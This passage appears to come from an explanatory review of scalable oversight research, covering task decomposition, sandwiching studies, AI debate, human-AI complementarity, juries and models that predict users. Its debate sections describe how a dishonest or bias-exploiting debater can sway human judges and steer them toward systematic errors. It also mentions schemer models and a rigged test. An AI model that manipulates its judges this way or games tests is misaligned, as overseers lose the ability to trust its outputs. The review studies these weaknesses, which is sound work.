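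On new expressions like those in training, the two networks did about equally well once they had enough examples. The researchers explain this with a proof that a network that sees everything can identify the relevant part with little overhead. But when the worked solutions were one and a half to two times as long as the longest in training, the network with isolated subtasks got 99.6% of the answers right and the other got 14.2%. Beyond five times the training length, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%.

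To find out why, the researchers planted shortcuts. In one test, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. Both networks then scored 100% on similar problems. When the researchers changed the problems so that the value no longer matched the answer, the network that could see the whole solution still copied it 92.7% of the time and got 7.0% right, while the network with irrelevant text hidden got 87.3% right. A network that can represent the correct rule can still learn a simpler one that happens to fit its training examples, and hiding the irrelevant text removes that option.

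Isolation helped so much with the arithmetic because each subtask contained everything needed to solve it. It caused the error with the passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, which lacked some of the necessary information. The networks were also tiny compared with commercial language models, which learn from far more varied text. But the same research group's March paper reports a similar pattern in a different task, judging positions on a four-by-four Go board. On searches longer than those in training, a small recursive model reproduced the whole correct search 38.5% of the time, against 1.0% for a model that kept everything in one text.

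### Many attempts at one question

Copies can also help by all attempting the same question instead of splitting it up. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. The researchers ran a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, eight times on each fault. Further model calls then rejected some attempts and compared the others in pairs, without seeing the hidden tests that decide whether a repair works.

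A single attempt fixed 67.0% of the faults. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 79.0%, and the system picked a correct one for 76.4%, achieving 78% of the possible improvement over a single attempt. With one comparison per pair, the system scored 75.5% at $0.97 per fault. Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, had a reported score of 76.4% at $1.05, although the two costs are not strictly comparable.

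The study separates coverage, which is whether any attempt is right, from identifiability, which is whether the system can tell which one. Suppose each of $k$ independent attempts is right with probability $\alpha$. Each of $m$ critics rejects a wrong attempt with probability at least $\beta$ and never rejects a right one. Each of $r$ votes on a pair prefers the right attempt with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \sigma$. The chance of ending up with a wrong answer is then at most

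$$(1-\alpha)^k + k^2 e^{-\beta m - 2r\sigma^2}$$

The first term covers the case where every attempt is wrong. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, eight attempts all fail about 6% of the time. The second term covers bad choices, and it shrinks with more votes even if each vote is only slightly better than chance. For example, if each vote is right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 independent votes is right about 85% of the time.

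However, votes from one model are rarely independent, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. For some questions $\alpha$ is zero, so no number of attempts will help. Going from eight attempts to sixteen raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%, and in 89% of the system's failures none of the eight attempts was correct.

Better information improved the choices more than extra votes did. In a test with another model, Qwen3.6-27B, letting the model that compared attempts look through the surrounding code raised the share of faults fixed from 67.0% to 69.6%, with the same attempts to choose from. In other tests, the model chose worse than a simple rule, or worse than random selection would have.

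### Do the gains build on one another?

Iterated amplification needs more than a one-time gain, because each round of distillation is supposed to produce a model that makes the next round better. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested a simple loop of this kind. A model with four billion parameters saw two examples of the desired output and wrote short programs to transform strings such as names and dates. An exact checker kept the programs that also worked on further examples, and the model trained on those programs. Strozzi repeated this for two rounds, with no larger model or person supplying answers.

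Strozzi uses "amplify" in a narrower sense than the word has in iterated amplification. Training amplifies if it makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach given many attempts. It compounds if the gains grow from round to round, or if the model starts to solve tasks that were out of its reach before. The number of attempts therefore matters, and the table shows the share of tasks for which at least one attempt was right.

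| Tasks and attempts | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, 8 attempts | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier tasks, 64 attempts | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder tasks, 8 attempts | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder tasks, 64 attempts | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the original with 8 attempts, but the original did better with 64 in all four of Strozzi's training runs. Training had made some correct programs more common and others rarer. The average gain also fell between rounds, from 7.2 to 1.9 percentage points on the easier tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones.

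A loop that amplifies only by sampling answers and keeping the good ones cannot teach the model an answer that never appears in the samples. Each round can also leave the next with less variety to select from. On the easier tasks, going from 8 to 64 attempts gained the original model 22 percentage points but the trained one only 8.5. The realistic benefit of such a loop is a model that does in a few attempts what used to take many, which saves money but doesn't lead step by step to superhuman ability.

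Iterated amplification can avoid this limit by splitting questions. A model may fail a long question in every direct attempt but still answer all its parts, and the combined answer then gives it something new to learn. This happened in the 2018 puzzles, where the network learned journeys twice as long in each round. But those puzzles came with a correct rule for splitting questions, which is a form of outside teaching. Strozzi's experiment didn't involve splitting questions, so it doesn't show whether gains would compound for a model that has to invent its own splits. One test would be to compare a tree's answers with the best of many direct attempts, using the same amount of compute, and see whether the tree solves questions that the direct attempts never do.

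The study also covers only one small model, one small string-transformation language, two rounds and four training runs. Strozzi points out that other researchers have reported new abilities after much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks. The result is hard to apply to oversight because the study used an exact checker, which kept every wrong program out of the training data. The tasks that most need amplified judgement have no such checker, so a loop on those tasks could spread errors as well as narrow the model's range.

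### Which tasks gain from splitting?

Splitting a task helps most when it has many parts that each make sense alone. Labelling thousands of entries is the clearest case. Zhang and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems with many linked steps each. Recursion raised its score from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess and from 53.6% to 86.7% on logic, but lowered it from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science. When they added hints about how to split the problems, the mathematics and computer science scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%, slightly above the scores without recursion. The model could solve the parts but often couldn't work out how to split the problem into them, a skill that iterated amplification expects $H$ to supply.

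Some of the gains from decomposition come from working around limits that later models don't have. GPT-3 could not have read a novel in one call, but GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens, enough for most novels. A theme that builds up through small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary, is now easier to catch by reading the whole book than by summarising it in pieces.

### Are readable sub-answers easier to audit?

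A tree leaves a record of questions and answers that a person can read. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, anyone who doubts the claim about the marriage proposal can trace it down the tree to the passage it came from. Reppert and colleagues used their records to examine a system for deciding whether a medical trial used a placebo. The system combined two methods, one based on the groups of patients in the trial and the other on reading every paragraph. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, and the records showed that nearly all of the gain came from reading the paragraphs. The researchers then found that a plain keyword search scored 94%, so the task needed little reasoning.

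Records can also show when a model reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. In the Go experiment, Yang and colleagues replayed each model's search and checked every move and verdict. The model that kept its reasoning in one text named the correct winner in 96.9% of ordinary test positions, but it did so with a valid search in only 81.6%. For the recursive model, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. An auditor who looked only at the final answers would have thought the two models almost equally good. The check relied on a program that had solved the game exactly, and Reppert's developers also had the correct answers, but an overseer of harder work would have neither such a program nor the answers.

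A model's written explanation can also differ from the process that produced its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that splitting questions into subquestions reduces this problem. One plausible reason is that each call receives only the text that other calls return, so a person can read the same sub-answers that the next step received. The record still doesn't show how a single call reached its answer.

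Checking each sub-answer separately is not enough, because the model may have combined them incorrectly. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models that answered every part of a question correctly still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. Large trees of sub-answers are also too long to read in full. If one answer in a thousand contains a serious error, an auditor who reads 50 at random has about a 5% chance of seeing it. The auditor would do better to start at the top and follow the answers that the verdict depends on most, which is how debate narrows a large tree to a single branch.

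## Do people judge better with a model's help?

A person who audits a tree of sub-answers is judging with a model's help. To test whether this help works, researchers need tasks whose answers they know but the person doesn't. The first studies found large gains. Later studies, with stricter comparisons, found that assisted people rarely did better than the model alone. In the largest of these later studies, people with help corrected fewer of the model's mistakes than people without help.

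### Sandwiching

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the usual experimental design, called sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, without consulting experts or anything experts have written. Experts then grade the results. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on good research as well as outdated and false claims, and clinicians check the advice. If a method keeps passing such tests, developers have some reason to trust it on tasks that no expert can grade.

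Most studies use questions with known answers instead of the experts. This makes experiments cheaper but limits them to questions with one clear answer, and much of the work that needs amplified judgement doesn't have one.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. People chatted with a language model while answering questions from the MMLU test, or questions about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to look through.

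| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did about ten percentage points better than the model alone and much better than people alone. But each result comes from four people, after the researchers dropped one person from each group who did unusually well without help. Unlike a real overseer, the participants also learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked.

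### Critiques and debates

Other early studies gave people more structured help. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Shi, Christ and colleagues note in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) that individual people performed better with CriticGPT than without it, but people and CriticGPT together did no better than CriticGPT alone.

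In an early test of debate in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that reading a single argument for each answer did not help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. Longer debates worked better. In 2023 Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story, and the judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, where they heard only one side. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

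In both successful studies, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Debaters can quote missing information to a judge, but a quotation can't give the judge the skill needed to follow a proof or a program. Shi and colleagues conclude from this literature that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. People may still get more from a debate than weak model judges do, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports.

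Another weakness of these experiments is their baseline. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In ordinary use, a model gives the answer it rates most likely, an arrangement called open consultancy. If the model is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts all its answers scores 90%, and an oversight method has to beat that to be useful. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that they know of no published test in which any method has beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

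In earlier debates between people at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language and then shifting its meaning. The proposed remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate. AISI notes that later experiments with people have not used this method, and that human debaters can only approximate it.

### How much did people's own knowledge contribute?

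Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the conversations from the 2022 sandwiching experiment. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that participants often answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

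A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could raise someone's score from 57.2% to about 80%, more than the participants achieved, even if they never evaluate an argument. The exam questions had four options, so someone who scores 57.2% alone might know about 43 answers in 100 and guess the other 57, getting 14 right by luck. If they ask the model about those 57 instead, and it is right 65.6% of the time, they get about 37 right. This assumes that people know which answers they know, and that the model does equally well on the questions they can answer and the ones they can't.

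This advantage shrinks as models improve, because a person adds nothing to a model that also knows those 43 answers. The evidence that participants used the strategy is indirect, since harder questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes even if nobody used it. The reanalysis also found no such pattern for the stories. Nobody knew those answers in advance, and participants could check the model's quotations against the text. The gain on the stories is therefore better evidence that people can make good use of an unreliable model.

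Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-choice questions on subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions alone and then talked to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly.

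People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 69% afterwards. They would have matched the model's score of 75% by accepting every answer. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and reached 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's score. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that these arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. However, they had not planned that analysis, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

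They also examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the correct answer. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Cross-examining a model can work, but people did not succeed often enough to make up for the times they rejected correct answers.

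### Confirmation bias

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each considered 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, which they knew was correct most of the time. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI. Half of them also received a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help check that particular answer.

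People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when they were wrong.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and believe information that fits what one already thinks. Many participants became more confident in an answer when they researched it and found nothing against it. Similarly, the payroll judge might look up the rules on overtime, see that the program's comments describe them correctly, and approve the program without asking about a month with five Fridays.

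The lists of suggested questions were also poor. Experts thought only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as most important. Better suggestions or expert judges might give better results. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple forms of help, so their results are little evidence about stronger ones, such as debates with several rounds.

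Their findings fit those of a 2024 review they cite, in which Vaccaro and colleagues looked at 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

### How much could people and models gain from each other?

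Complementarity means that a human and a model together judge more accurately than either does alone. It is possible only if they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measure this with two quantities:

$$\Omega = \Pr(\text{person right, model wrong}), \qquad R = \Pr(\text{person wrong, model right})$$

They call $\Omega$ the opportunity, because choosing the person's answer on those items would correct an error, and $R$ the risk, because choosing it there would introduce one. A perfect selector always picks a right answer if either side has one, so its accuracy is

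$$\Pr(\text{model right}) + \Omega$$

and its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$. If a person and a model are each right 65% of the time but fail on the same items, $\Omega$ is zero and the selector gains nothing. If the person is right on 13% of items where the model is wrong, the selector reaches 78%.

The researchers measured these quantities on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts, detecting deception and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Between July and August 2026, 416 people recruited online made 35,613 judgements. Each item received at least three judgements without help and at least three with each of two kinds of help. The researchers took the most common answer in each group as the people's verdict.

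Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always chose the right answer when the two disagreed would have reached 78.0%. Pairing two models would have helped less, because their errors overlapped more. On the test items, always choosing correctly between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have reached 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for people paired with either model.

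These figures come from tasks that the researchers chose because they were difficult for models. They rejected any dataset on which a test model scored 70% or more, which ruled out several that were otherwise suitable. On easier tasks, people would have fewer model errors to correct.

### When help removes useful corrections

One kind of help was a list of three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The list was in random order and left out Sonnet's confidence in each answer, so that people would not just choose the one Sonnet was most confident in. With this help, people's accuracy fell slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

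The other kind of help was subtask delegation. Gemini divided the task into parts, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person, who could also edit Gemini's answers. Gemini then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review. Accuracy with delegation was 64.5%, two points higher than without help.

That average hides a loss. On the items that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the items it got right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 points. Converted to 1,000 items and rounded, the results are:

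| People's correct answers | Gemini right (634 items) | Gemini wrong (366 items) | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 492 | 133 | 625 |
| With delegation | 565 | 80 | 645 |
| Change | +73 | −53 | +20 |

The 73 extra correct answers are on items Gemini also got right, so developers could have got them from Gemini alone. The 53 lost answers are on items Gemini got wrong, where people could have corrected it. If developers could always pick the correct answer when either Gemini or the people had it, they would get 767 items right using people's unaided answers, but only 714 using their aided ones. Developers who looked only at people's average accuracy would think the help had worked.

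The three suggested answers had the same effect. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and on those it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. This matters most when a missed error is dangerous. In one set of detailed plans for AI agents, people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with delegation. With either kind of help, though, they wrongly rejected fewer safe plans.

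Two patterns in the records may explain why people corrected less. In one deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time. On the cultural knowledge questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own. Some of the harm may also have come from a weaker assistant. On one set of factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people, and people's accuracy with suggested answers fell by 26.3 points. On a set about fair treatment of different groups, though, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

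All these comparisons are observational. The researchers collected the three sets of judgements in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the agents' plans without help, while 43 did so with delegation, so differences between the people could explain part of the results. We also cannot tell which kind of help is better, because Sonnet supplied one and Gemini the other. Still, accuracy on the model's errors fell by a similar amount in both comparisons, as we would expect if people tend to adopt a model's answers.

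### Choosing between the person and the model

Developers could avoid this loss by collecting people's answers without help and then choosing between those answers and the model's. Jain and colleagues studied this method, which they call hybridization. It requires a way to tell which answer to trust, usually by comparing confidence. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the more accurate source alone.

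Confidence only weakly predicts whether an answer is right. When a right answer and a wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for the level of agreement among the people. A model's confident errors are especially hard to catch this way, because the system never passes those items to a person.

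*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reached a similar result with a different model and mostly different tasks. Its 1,886 questions covered general knowledge, long documents and deception, among other subjects. GPT-5-mini was about 19 points more accurate than people. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and combining human and model answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

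Xu and colleagues gave people help only on the items where the model was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. People improved mainly on items where the model's suggestions were right, gaining 17.4 points. Their 5.3-point gain on items where the model was wrong could have been chance.

The May study did not find the loss of corrections that appeared in October. It covered fewer than 200 difficult items, on which people had few correct answers to lose. In the October study, people got the model's help on every item, including those where the model was confident and wrong. Neither study found that help made people reliably better at catching errors.

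In the May study, subtask delegation helped with tasks that split into separate parts, adding 25 points on questions about long stories and 10 on fact-checking. It added nothing on the deception tasks, where the model divided a conversation into questions about its subject but included none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, someone reviewing payroll code might ask what each function does but never whether anyone wrote it to steal money.

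Giving people evidence without the model's conclusion is more promising. Jain and colleagues found that people who saw search results and quotations this way relied on the model more appropriately. Shi and colleagues see this as a good place to start. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They had not tested either idea on their new tasks.

### Biased judges in debates

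Debate is supposed to protect people from a persuasive but wrong model by giving it an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can still win votes by exploiting known biases in human judgement. They had language models debate four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the stories.

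The researchers made one ordinary debate for each story and 64 altered versions, in which they rewrote one side's arguments to appeal to a particular bias. They altered the honest side as often as the dishonest one and kept the facts of the story the same, so they could separate the effect of presentation from the effect of being right. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

Altering a side's arguments shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift makes judges more accurate if the altered side is right and less accurate if it is wrong. If a debater can win this way during training, the training gives it a weaker incentive to be right.

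Judges were also more accurate when the honest side spoke first, identifying the culprit 63% of the time, compared with 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, with the honest side first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the gap may reflect which stories were harder. Accuracy was low overall partly by design, because the researchers chose as the innocent suspect the person readers of the story had most often blamed.

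The 8.6 points don't measure the effect of a typical biased argument, because Liu and colleagues first tried the altered debates on six language models and kept only the debates that moved at least one model's verdict towards the altered side and none away from it. They also told the debaters which biases to exploit, so the study doesn't show whether models would learn to exploit them in training. It does show that giving the opponent a chance to reply did not cancel the effect.

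After giving their verdicts, 30% of participants with an altered debate correctly identified the altered side. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Awareness of the bias may have protected them, but they may also have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, so a checklist directing judges to such evidence is worth testing.

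### Errors that debaters can steer towards

Developers can deal with random mistakes by asking more people or asking again. Systematic errors are harder to deal with because people make them in the same direction every time. AISI lists several sources, including limited attention, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots. Debate makes these errors more dangerous, since a debater who knows which mistakes judges tend to make can steer the argument toward those mistakes.

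Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original paper on debate and now works at AISI, proposed a partial solution in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). In his model, a debate ends in small questions that a person answers. Let $H(x)$ be the person's answer to question $x$, and let $\mu$ be a distribution over questions. He assumes that the person is wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of them, though nobody knows which:

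$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H(x)\ \text{is wrong}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may replace the person's answers with anything he likes on any set of questions that makes up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only when she has an argument that survives errors in any such set. If her case for the payroll program rests on one answer about one line of code, Bob can override that answer and win. To win, she needs evidence from enough different questions that Bob can't override all of it.

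The weakness is the choice of $\mu$. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they usually see, but trained debaters might send them almost only questions from that 1%. Developers could instead use the distribution of questions that the debaters actually send, which they can observe, but developers would then have to assume that people are nearly always right about those questions, some of which may be very strange.

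In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ for questions without independently known answers. He also worried that Bob could override every answer that bears on a particular subject, since any one subject is a tiny part of all possible questions. On the first point, Irving replied that larger and more expert teams can sometimes give better answers to compare with. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly, which he conceded "isn't amazing". The resulting $\varepsilon$ may be too small to cover people's real error rate.

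### When does a jury help?

Another AISI researcher, Konstantinos Voudouris, has proposed having several people judge each debate. In a February 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, he argued that these juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can make judgments worse when jurors share a bias.

The mathematical case for juries comes from the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: there are two options, and the jurors are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent of one another. If each of $n$ jurors is right with probability $p$, and $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

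$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With 11 jurors who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each juror right only 40% of the time on certain questions, the majority is right on only about 25% of them, so the jury does worse than a single juror.

A jury can therefore do better than a single juror in tests but be easier to exploit. If one question in five triggers the bias, a single juror is right 64% of the time overall and the jury about 79%. If a debater steers every argument towards the bias, the single juror is right 40% of the time and the jury 25%. Developers would need to test juries on the questions that trained debaters bring to them, as well as on ordinary ones.

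Even without such a trap, correlation limits what extra jurors can add. A standard approximation says that $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 11 jurors are worth fewer than three, and no jury, however large, is worth more than about three and a third. Panels of language models have the same problem, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates.

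Giving every juror the same assistant could raise this correlation, because a wrong suggestion would mislead them all. The evidence from the 2022 sandwiching experiment is limited and mixed. Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of four people in a vote weighted by confidence. On the exam questions, voting raised accuracy by 8.8 points for people without the model but only 2.6 points for people with it, as one would expect if the model had led them to the same mistakes. On the stories, voting helped people with the model more (9.2 points) than people without it (1.4 points), perhaps because each person had used the model to look up different passages.

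Jurors could keep their errors more independent by recording a verdict before seeing any help, or by using different models. AISI also asks whether they should discuss a case before voting. Discussion lets a juror who has spotted an error tell the others, but a confident juror could also persuade them of a mistake.

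## Can a model's answer stand in for a person's judgement?

A developer who needs verdicts on ten thousand debates cannot convene a jury for each one, and may ask a model what a jury would say instead. Whether that is good enough depends on what the model's answer is supposed to replace. To say that a model can stand in for a person may mean any of these:

- Individual prediction: the model gives the answer that a particular person would give.
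- Average prediction: the model gives the answers that people give on average.
- Considered prediction: the model gives the answer that a person would reach after more thought.
- Equal accuracy: the model is right as often as the person.

Suppose Hugh, a manager, has ten minutes to decide whether a payroll program written by a model is safe to use. He checks two payslips and approves it. Most managers in his position would reject it because they distrust any program a model wrote. With a free week, Hugh would discover that the program pays overtime twice in months with five Fridays, and he would reject it too. A model that correctly predicts Hugh's decision today will answer "approve", even though "reject" is the right answer about the program and is what most managers, and Hugh himself after a week, would say.

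A model can also correctly predict a person's considered judgement and still give the wrong answer. If Hugh misunderstands the law on overtime and nothing he reads corrects him, he will still approve the program after a week, and a model that predicts him faithfully will repeat his mistake. A model that is as accurate as Hugh may also often disagree with him. If each judges 70 of 100 programs correctly and their errors are independent, they are both right on 49 programs and both wrong on 9, so they give the same verdict on only 58.

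In HCH, every copy has to answer as Hugh would, so a model that plays the copies has to predict Hugh in particular. It has to do this even in situations he has never been in, such as reading ten replies from himself, and in HCH-P its errors pass up the tree. If the model predicted the average person instead, the tree's answers would reflect the average person's values. A model that is as accurate as Hugh but doesn't predict his individual answers is enough only for questions that have a right answer.

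### Models as amplifiers of the user

The blog post *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* proposes training models to make considered predictions directly. Developers usually train a language model to be an assistant, a helpful character separate from the user. An amplifier would instead predict what the user would produce with more time, energy or resources. It would take the current state of something, such as a document or an inbox, and what the user wants to do, and output the new state. If the user asked for an essay on the American Civil War, the amplifier would write the essay the user would have written after several hours of research.

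The post argues that having a model do what it thinks the user would do is safer than having it act as an assistant, because the user is a real person and there is a fact about what they would do, even in an unfamiliar situation. There is no such fact about the assistant, whose behaviour so far is consistent both with being helpful by nature and with waiting for a chance to betray the user. A model that does what it thinks the user would do is unlikely to deceive them or cheat, unless they would do so themselves. The post's best example is autocomplete, since even a perfect version would type something harmful only if the user had been about to type it.

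An amplifier that predicts an afternoon's work can do no more than the user can do in an afternoon. To get more out of it, developers have to ask about a more generous hypothetical, and the post describes how the prediction then loses its anchor. Its example is a user who wants a work of fiction:

1. Working alone for a few hours, the user would write a short story. People really do this, so developers can compare the prediction with the real thing.
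2. With a year, the user might write a novel. The post places iterated amplification here, since many short-lived copies of the user approximate one person with a lot of time. But nobody spends a year on most tasks, and it is unclear what a year's work on an email to one's manager would look like.
3. With a million dollars, the user could hire a team to make a film. The model now has to predict the hired people too, and some of them may have aims of their own or be dishonest.
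4. With a free and devoted assistant, the user would do nothing except make the request. The post treats today's chatbots as this case. It is the strangest of all, because nothing in the world determines what such an assistant would do.

The safety argument is therefore strongest for short tasks, where the amplifier is least useful. Developers can check predictions of an afternoon's work, but for a year's work they have to trust that the model's accuracy carries over. Real users also do things that nobody would want a model to copy. For example, an accurate prediction of what a tired programmer would do the night before a deadline might include rigging a test to pass. A model with another aim could also predict the user well throughout training, just as it could imitate Hugh.

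### Does further training make a model a worse predictor?

Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further because, as the post points out, a model trained to maximise reward is hardly predicting anything. The post suggests avoiding this kind of training altogether if possible, and otherwise starting from a model that predicts a well-defined person, such as the user. This might be safer because training can easily find a schemer among the many characters that fit the description "helpful assistant", but users would not scheme against themselves. The post calls this "a wild guess" and does not test it.

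Making a model useful may also make it worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models after post-training, which turns them into assistants. The data covered 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. The post-trained model predicted people's responses less well in almost every comparison. The average loss was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But in Alibaba's Qwen models the loss grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, while the base models kept improving.

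The loss from post-training was much clearer in games that last several rounds. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 decisions that people made while bargaining, negotiating, deciding whether to trust a seller or playing repeated games. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained one in 22. The researchers suggest that post-training teaches a model what people approve of, whereas people in long games also bluff and retaliate. The post-trained models predicted better by about four to one in games with only one round, and by about two to one on choices between simple lotteries. In these cases, people behave more as a textbook recommends.

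Neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because post-training also includes learning from examples. Binz and colleagues also found that further training can improve predictions. Centaur, a model trained on records of human choices, predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, on tasks it had not seen. The effect of training therefore depends on what it rewards. Developers could presumably keep an amplifier a good predictor by training it on what people actually do, but that would not make it better than people at the task. Rewarding it for results could make it better, but would also reward departures from what the user would do that improve results.

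### How well do models predict people on average?

The best evidence that models can simulate people's answers concerns averages across groups. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In each experiment, some participants received a treatment, such as a message about vaccines, and the researchers measured its effect by comparing their answers with those of the other participants. Hewitt and colleagues then had GPT-4 answer as people of various backgrounds would, with and without each treatment. Across 476 treatments, the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, which was as accurate as human forecasters' predictions or more so. According to Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects*,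 GPT-4 did just as well on studies published after its training, so it was not just remembering the results.

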